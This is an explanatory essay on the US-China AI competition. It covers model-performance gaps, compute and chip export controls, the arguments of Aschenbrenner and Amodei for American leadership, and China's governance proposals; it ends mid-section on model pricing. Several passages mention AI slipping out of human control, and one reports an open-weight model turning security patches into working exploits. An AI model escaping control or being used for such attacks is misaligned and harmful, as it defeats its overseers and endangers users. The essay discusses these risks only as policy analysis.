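# The AI race between the United States and China: whose AI should lead, and whether a country should stay out

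## What the two countries are competing over, and where they stand

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Many officials and executives say the two countries are in a race that one will win and the other will lose. Critics of this claim call it the race narrative.

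Other countries have AI companies, but none at the level of those in the United States and China. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, attributes this to the amount of talent, data, energy and computing power that frontier work requires, which only these two countries can realistically bring together. Several years ago, Britain and France could still hope to keep up.

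### What the word "race" covers

Most news coverage is about which model is the most capable. The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called *frontier models*, and developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. This contest has no set end, and a release that takes the lead is overtaken by another some weeks later.

Other people think the race has a finish line, either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" for AI in general, which makes some official statements hard to interpret.) A lead of a few months could matter enormously if whoever gets there first can stop everyone else from following. Otherwise,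 getting there first would matter about as much as any other AI release.

Governments have the most direct control over compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. The United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips, and China is trying to make the most of what it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national computing network, launched in 2022, that pools capacity across the country, with a target of over 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second).

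The two countries also compete over military AI, which no public leaderboard covers. China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defense and attack, according to testimony by Kyle Chan that Brookings published in April 2026.

The two countries are also competing over diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. A country could trail in models and still gain more from them if its factories and offices adopted them faster. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities have both pushed Chinese developers to compete on more than frontier models. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, similarly reads the August 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing as a sign that attention is moving from benchmark scores to robots and manufacturing. The writer Dan Wang reports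 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that some Chinese researchers believe joining models to robots will reach general intelligence sooner than improving the models alone, so work on robots may also be part of the frontier race.

In the remaining contest, the two countries compete for sales and influence abroad by trying to get the rest of the world to adopt their models, chips and standards. A country's lead in one of the other contests can help its rival in this one. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

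### How developers make a frontier model

Training requires many thousands of specialized chips working together. The American company Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips in AI data centers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

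The developer also needs a huge body of text, code and images as training data. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each error the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Carefully selected data can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a model with nearly 90 times as many parameters.

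At this point the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training then shapes how it answers, what it refuses and what character it shows. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, made one form of post-training cheaper. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks them against rules set in advance, and training shifts the model toward the better ones. This removes the need for people to label the answers or for a second model to judge them. Post-training can also produce a new flagship without another round of basic training. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a three-trillion-parameter model from October 2026, is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

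Developers can take a shortcut called distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Wang thinks this has helped Chinese labs stay close behind American ones.

A finished model is a file of parameters, or weights. A company can keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet, which makes the model closed, or it can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the company cannot take it back. China's leading labs mostly publish their weights and America's mostly do not, so comparisons of open and closed models are usually also comparisons of China and the United States. But in March 2026, the Chinese model that human voters rated highest was a closed one from ByteDance, which scored ten points above the best open-weight model.

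### From 2017 to December 2026

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The United States starts to require a license, which it presumes it will deny, for shipping cutting-edge chips to China, as *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
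- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, and major American technology stocks temporarily lose over a trillion dollars in value.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race," and days later China proposes its own plan for global AI governance.
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
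- **September 24, 2026:** Trump and President Xi Jinping are due to meet in Washington for a summit, by the account in Dominican Republic Post's *China vs US* (2026).
- **November 4, 2026:** Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- **November 2026:** The US Commerce Department requires licenses to ship top chips to overseas data centers that serve large Chinese clients.
- **December 1, 2026:** Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

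### The gap between models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index keeps a common scale over the years. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Among models that anyone can download, China therefore leads the United States by about three months.

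The 93-day figure grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. It was 64 on the day Kimi's weights came out. It would have been 52 on October 23, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service. Earlier releases had roughly similar lags, at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

In cybersecurity the gap is larger. On October 16, 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cyber index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. It scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, the group's running collection of findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that far behind is still dangerous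 if misused. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI, which judged that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed," with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is based on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39.

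Under the usual chess formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its matches. With a 39-point lead, voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, according to the scores that Fortune (2026) reports, which works out to 85% or more. The gap has therefore narrowed, but the "2.7%" figure means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions. Votes between two good answers to an ordinary question also don't measure which model would finish a week of difficult engineering.

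### Why estimates run from three months to nine

The estimates differ partly because people compare different things. Raschka takes the best open model on one day. Epoch AI averaged over January to May 2026 on its own broad index and got four months. The gap also varies by skill, and is seven months for reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Even indexes from the same testing firm can give different results. Kimi K3.1 Pro only matches Claude Fable 5.1 on the scale Raschka uses. But Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that at launch it beat Fable 5.1 by 55 to 53 on Artificial Analysis's main index and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

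Whether developers could have seen the test matters at least as much, because public questions can leak into training data and inflate a score. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It found that open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The analysis used only about 110 data points, but a larger gap on private benchmarks is what one would expect if public scores overstate how well open models perform.

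Tests also become less informative as models improve. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a scale where the best model of the period gets 100. Scores this close to the maximum may mean that the models are equally good or that the test can no longer measure the difference between them.

These figures all leave out models that outsiders cannot use. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese labs also hold models back before release, so the gap between the two countries' best internal systems could be wider or narrower than the public one, and nobody outside the companies can measure it.

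Performance in real use is even harder to measure. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects closed labs to pull ahead in some work, possibly by training directly on their users' feedback, while open models take a growing share of repetitive automated tasks. Lambert thinks the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

The nine-month figures have less evidence behind them. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months but gives no method. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models may slip "up to nine months" behind. Three months is probably the low end of the American lead, for released models on well-known tests. The evidence better supports a lead of six months or more on cybersecurity and on tests that developers have not seen.

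### Compute, money, people, power and robots

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That ratio of about seven to one matches Wang's, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips.

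Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of about two million, or 12% of the world total of 17.1 million, which is reasonably close to the customs estimate. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, and this remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to Institute for Progress research cited in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*.

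China's own chip industry will not close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. American policy could narrow the gap faster. TIME reported that the export rules of January 2026 could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200 chips, more than double what Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year.

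Spending and revenue follow a similar pattern. According to Chan's testimony, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, among the largest Chinese investors, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they also have less income to spend on their next models.

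The evidence on talent is mixed. American labs still draw many researchers from China with higher pay and more compute, though Wang believes China has more researchers overall. The Next Web (2026), summarizing the Stanford report, reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. That figure measures the yearly flow and mostly doesn't reflect the people who came earlier. China accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of its AI publications, although such counts are a poor measure of quality.

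China is well ahead in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. Much of the new Chinese capacity is wind and solar, which run only part of the time, so the difference in actual output is smaller than ten to one. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes an "electron gap" that could help China catch up. But training a model also requires chips, which Chinese labs still lack.

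China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. This reflects manufacturing as much as AI, since many factory robots repeat a fixed motion and use no advanced model. But it means Chinese firms have far more machines to put better models into.

The United States is ahead by some months in models and by a wide margin in compute and money, while China is ahead in power and robots. People who accept these figures still disagree about what a government should do because they answer three questions differently. How does believing in a race affect the countries that believe in it? Do AI products carry the values of the country that made them, so that users elsewhere have reason to care whose model they get? And should a country stay out of the race, either by slowing down while it leads or by never entering?

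## The case that the United States and its allies should lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI will decide which countries have economic and military power.
2. Somebody will build the most powerful AI first, whether or not the United States tries to.
3. The leading country's political system will shape what people use AI for.
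4. Other countries are safer when a democracy leads than when a one-party state does.
5. So the United States should lead, together with its allies.

The case centers on the United States because no other democracy has companies at the frontier of AI. The fullest versions come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner made his in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei has made his in three long essays since October 2024.

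### Why it would matter who leads

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligence could fit a century of military research into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would create a technological gap as large as the one in the Gulf War.

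This depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a country two years ahead would have weapons about four years more advanced, and rival armies have often coexisted despite gaps that large. There is a large, separate dispute over whether any lead in AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up.

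In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei reaches a similar view by imagining "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." A government with 100 million such AI workers could, for example, assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research, and 10 million to making drones. Amodei thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

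Advocates also think holding back would not prevent any of this. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement on them. Aschenbrenner adds that a treaty would be unstable even if both sides signed it. Late Cold War treaties left each side with thousands of warheads, so a small violation gained the cheater very little. Cheating would be far more tempting if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive.

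One argument for democracies leading is that AI could make dictatorships stronger and harder to end. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei worries that AI will remove this limit. Armed drones would fire on a crowd if ordered to, and a powerful model could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Aschenbrenner points out that an obedient robotic army would never stage a coup, so a dictatorship that had one might last indefinitely. He also argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so it is safer to keep a system that can correct its mistakes. He says this case for democracy doesn't assume that Western values are better.

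The main evidence about China is its government's record at home. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's paper on competition with China, cites Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and adds that China exports such technology to other autocracies. This is good evidence of how the Chinese government treats its own people, but weaker evidence that other countries would be safer under American leadership, since a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad. Advocates therefore also point to Beijing's threats against Taiwan and its hacking of foreign governments and companies. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but considers its record too bad to take the chance.

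China did not need a frontier model to carry out its surveillance in Xinjiang. An American lead of a year or two would therefore do little for the people there, and Amodei's worry about repression is a more direct reason for keeping advanced AI away from the Chinese state than for being ahead of China.

### Reaching powerful AI first

Aschenbrenner and Amodei care most about who first builds AGI or something beyond it. Amodei's plan, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes as a best guess, is an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it (the "carrot"). Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace,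 the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same deal.

By June 2026 the proposed coalition came with conditions for joining. Members would share chips freely and defend each other against hostile AI, but they would have to coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met the standards.

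In May 2026, Anthropic called for policies that could "lock in a 12-24 month lead." The company does not think the competition has a finish line, and says the word "race" can misleadingly suggest one. It counts adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as parts of the competition, but ranks model intelligence first.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about where China is weak. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China might well make enough good chips within a few years and could outbuild the United States in power plants. He saw theft as the urgent problem. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips is holding Chinese labs back. The evidence since 2024 favors Anthropic on chips, because forecasts put Huawei's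 output of AI compute in 2026 at only a few percent of Nvidia's.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* observes that the passage reads like an insertion, in a style that doesn't match the rest of the report. The proposal shows that the idea had official supporters but adds little to the argument for it.

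In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to start "working very hard with allies" to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

### A world that runs on American technology

The Trump administration has mostly argued for American dominance in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a race for "global dominance" and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this to the space race, but unlike a Moon landing, having the largest ecosystem is a lead that a country can lose the next year. In the White House announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the aim as making sure "that the world continues to run on American technology." David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar when the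 plan came out, became the best-known advocate of this view.

Supporters of American leadership use the term "stack" for the American chips, data centers, models and applications that run on top of one another. A foreign hospital system that builds on American chips and models will train its staff on them and write its software for them, so it will probably buy American again. Those sales pay for the next round of American research, and other countries' technical standards develop around American products. Under this view, the United States could lead even if a Chinese model had the top benchmark score for a few months.

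The administration set up a program to export American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes packages that include hardware, models, cybersecurity and applications for schools, farms and hospitals. Companies propose the packages and the Commerce Department chooses among them. The chosen packages can get government loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

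This reversed the approach of the Biden administration, which in January 2025 had proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the rules angered allies and that Trump withdrew them and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. The Trump administration reasoned that foreign buyers will get AI from somebody. It called failing to meet their demand an "unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

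### Whether to sell China the chips

These two ideas of leadership lead to opposite policies when a Chinese company wants to buy an Nvidia chip. If the goal is to reach superintelligence first, the United States should refuse the sale, because the chip would help its only serious rival train AI. If the goal is market share, it should allow the sale, which takes business from Huawei and keeps the buyer's engineers writing software for American hardware. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China makes sense on the market-share view but was a serious mistake on the superintelligence view, because it could give Chinese companies far more computing power for training.

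Amodei compares selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. He believes that China is several years from making frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI will probably arrive before then. If so, keeping Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia into the late 2030s is useless, because the decisive period will have passed. But if powerful AI is decades away, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and plenty of time to catch up. I expect that two officials who agreed on when powerful AI will arrive would agree on most of the rest, so timing is probably the main source of disagreement.

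Some evidence suggests that selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on imports. Anthropic notes that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the export controls, so they would presumably continue either way. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's own chipmaking. Anthropic chose whom to quote, but the timing of the programs is easy to check.

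Anthropic also argues that letting Chinese companies use American chips in China could reduce American market share abroad. Huawei would have more chips left to export, and cheap Chinese data centers could then spread through poorer countries. Selling American chips to other countries has a similar problem, because the buyers can run Chinese models on them, as Bresnick found.

Both camps want some controls and some exports. The White House plan also calls for closing loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment, and Anthropic supports exporting American AI to countries outside China. Apart from China itself, the camps differ most over data centers in friendly autocracies. Aschenbrenner wants the large computing clusters in the United States, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money." Amodei worries that such a government could seize a data center and use the AI inside it, but considers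 this a smaller danger than China.

### How a lead could buy time for safety

If an American company close to superintelligence found that it couldn't reliably control its newest model, it would want to pause, or move computing power from making the model stronger to making it safe. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay. If the United States were two years ahead, it would still lead by a year and a half, but if it were only two months ahead, it would fall four months behind, and fear of that would probably stop anyone from accepting the delay. Aschenbrenner describes the delay as "cashing in" part of the lead. Amodei calls the lead a "buffer" that democracies can use to work more carefully, and he wants to create it by denying China chips, so on this argument export controls are also a safety policy.

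The American lead is currently three to nine months, so a six-month delay would leave the United States anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. The argument therefore supports building a much larger lead before giving any of it up, but the lead has been shrinking. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that a leading Chinese model had matched GPT-4 more than a year after its release. In Raschka's comparison, the best open Chinese model is now only about three months behind. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and distillation, and expects the gap to grow if the government stops all three. That could well be right, but nobody has shown that enforcement would produce a lead of 12 months, let alone 24.

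It is also unclear whether American companies would use a longer lead over China to work on safety. They compete with each other, and a company that paused for six months would lose customers to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Without common rules, they might just use the extra time to race one another. Amodei argues that democracies should bind all their companies with the same rules. In June 2026 he proposed outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block those that fail. Five months earlier, he had complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals.

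Aschenbrenner would also use the lead to bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner says that this worked for nuclear weapons, but in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union refused its proposal for international control. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and helped to write the terms. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a government that expected to lose permanently might also attack its rival's data centers instead of signing. Anthropic makes the more modest claim that a large lead would give Americans more influence in safety talks with China.

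### Objections and replies

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy, arguing that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines." The politics of the winning country matter only if it can control what it has built. Amodei agrees that losing control is a real danger but thinks careful developers can probably avoid it. Much of this disagreement is about which outcome is more likely, so someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is much more likely than runaway AI will tend to side with Amodei.

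Other critics doubt that American leadership would mean democratic control. A handful of companies own the leading American models, and voters have no direct say in what they build. Amodei accepts part of this, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone. Supporters of American leadership usually reply that American voters can at least elect people who will change the law, while Chinese citizens can't. That difference matters to Americans, but it matters less to someone in Brazil or Kenya, who can't vote in either country.

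A worse possibility is that an American president or company uses the technology to take power. The argument about obedient machines applies to any government, since a democracy also relies on soldiers who will refuse an illegal order. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also lists AI companies. His remedies include a way for judges to switch off autonomous weapons, a ban on using them at home, and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data. These were still proposals in June 2026. Amodei wants every member of the coalition to have safeguards like these, a condition the United States arguably does not yet meet.

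A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, takes the objection further. The critic accuses Amodei of crudely dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and is alarmed that he would arm a military under the present American government. Amodei replies that democracies can't defend themselves against autocracies with advanced AI unless they have it too. This is a fair answer to someone who would give the American military no AI at all, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who wants the legal limits in place before the military gets AI.

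Allies may not want to follow Washington. The plan for a US-led coalition depends on them because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are essential to the chip supply chain, but those companies lose money by refusing to sell to China. CNAS thinks the United States will need sustained diplomacy to rebuild its reputation. Amodei promises that coalition members would share chips and keep full authority over their own affairs. But the United States proposed one set of worldwide chip rules in January 2025 and dropped it within months, so allies have reason to wonder how long the next promise will last. The export program gives them another reason for reluctance because it treats them mainly as customers.

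Several advocates stand to profit. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built around the thesis of *Situational Awareness*. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that the company has a $200 million Pentagon contract. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed the Manhattan-style program, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it makes money when China can buy its chips.

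Amodei's defenders can point out that the proposed testing rules would bind Anthropic too. Critics can answer that a large company can afford rules that would put a small one out of business. Neither point shows whether the argument is right. Outside researchers, who have less at stake, have confirmed that the United States has far more compute than China. But none have confirmed that tighter controls would produce a lead of a year or more, or that American companies would use the extra time to make AI safer.

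## The case China makes, and why other countries use Chinese models

Most countries will never build a frontier model, and the American case mainly offers them a place in a coalition led by the United States. Chinese officials tell these countries that AI should belong to everyone, that each government may set its own rules for it, and that China will help poorer countries use it. Many people abroad who use Chinese models have probably never heard this argument. They use the models because the models are cheap and anyone can download them.

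### What Chinese officials propose

Xi proposed a set of principles for governing AI in October 2023, a year after the United States began restricting advanced chips. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system," a phrase that covers one-party states. It says companies should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and developers should make AI available on open-source terms. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. It doesn't name the United States, but the chip controls fit the description. Chinese officials still hold this view of sovereignty. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 plan on AI ethics that again asks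 countries to develop their own approaches to governance.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, published days after the White House's "Winning the Race" plan, describes AI as an "international public good." In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published model weights come close, because copying a file costs almost nothing. Chips and electricity are not public goods, since a chip that is busy with one user's work can't do another's. China's plan therefore also calls on leading countries to help poorer ones with data centers, joint laboratories, training and datasets. But it supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, and it doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive.

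At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping promised help with AI over the next five years (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi, 2026). He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars, set up cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. The training offer is small, at seven or eight people per country per year if divided evenly among the roughly 130 countries that call themselves developing. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that a government plan released the same day includes further measures, such as wider access to computing power.

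Chinese officials also say that AI must stay under human control. Xi called in Shanghai for better measures against "loss of control." In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of outside specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She warns that "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes safety more seriously now that Chinese models are near the frontier, though it still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

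Xi repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, asking for more coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments had already agreed to keep humans in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

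These principles suit China's interests, since it can't buy the best chips and would gain from a rule against withholding them. But a country in Africa or Latin America could support the same rule for its own reasons. It also has no say over who may buy Nvidia's chips, and it may not want its access to AI to depend on its relations with Washington.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an institution to promote these ideas, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Brazil, also a founding member, sent a minister, according to Brasil de Fato's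 *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The membership shows that a fair number of governments like the idea, but the organization was still preparing to begin full operations, so there is no record of its work to judge yet.

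Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies to govern technology were not very successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they didn't write. But she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes the effort has real support.

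Members may also get easier access to Chinese technology. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). This resembles the "carrot" in Amodei's plan, but Amodei would ask members to reject AI-powered repression in return, while China's principles include staying out of other countries' internal affairs.

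### The charge that America wants to contain China

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Several Chinese analysts told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the two sides wanted the same thing. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who says officials want to preserve American dominance and companies want to keep competitors from closing the gap. Ma says the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" and predicts that none will really slow down.

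This is partly true. In his appeal, Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese labs, and he writes openly in his essays that democracies should stay ahead of China.

But the charge explains much less about other Americans who want to slow down. Max Tegmark argues against racing China at all, and mandatory testing of American models would do nothing by itself to hold China back. The charge is also very hard to disprove, because if speeding up and slowing down both count as containment, almost no AI policy an American official could propose would count as evidence against it.

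Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, blames talk of a race rather than Washington. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that such talk is making both countries more suspicious, so that they start to read each other's precautions as attacks and their researchers become less willing to share what they know about risks. Xiao is especially worried about accidents. If an AI system fails and disrupts another country's networks, officials there may have very little time to tell whether it was a malfunction or an attack.

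Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic while trust is so low, but suggests the two countries could start smaller, by comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms, practicing their response to a failure and setting up a way to communicate during an incident. Xiao disagrees only mildly with the official line and doesn't criticize any Chinese policy by name. But unlike the analysts in the Global Times, Xiao asks Beijing as well as Washington to act.

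### Why people abroad choose Chinese models

Price is probably the biggest reason other countries use Chinese models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, its comparable model. In an analysis that the Global Times quotes, the bank JPMorgan judged that two newer Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models while being free to download and much cheaper to run.

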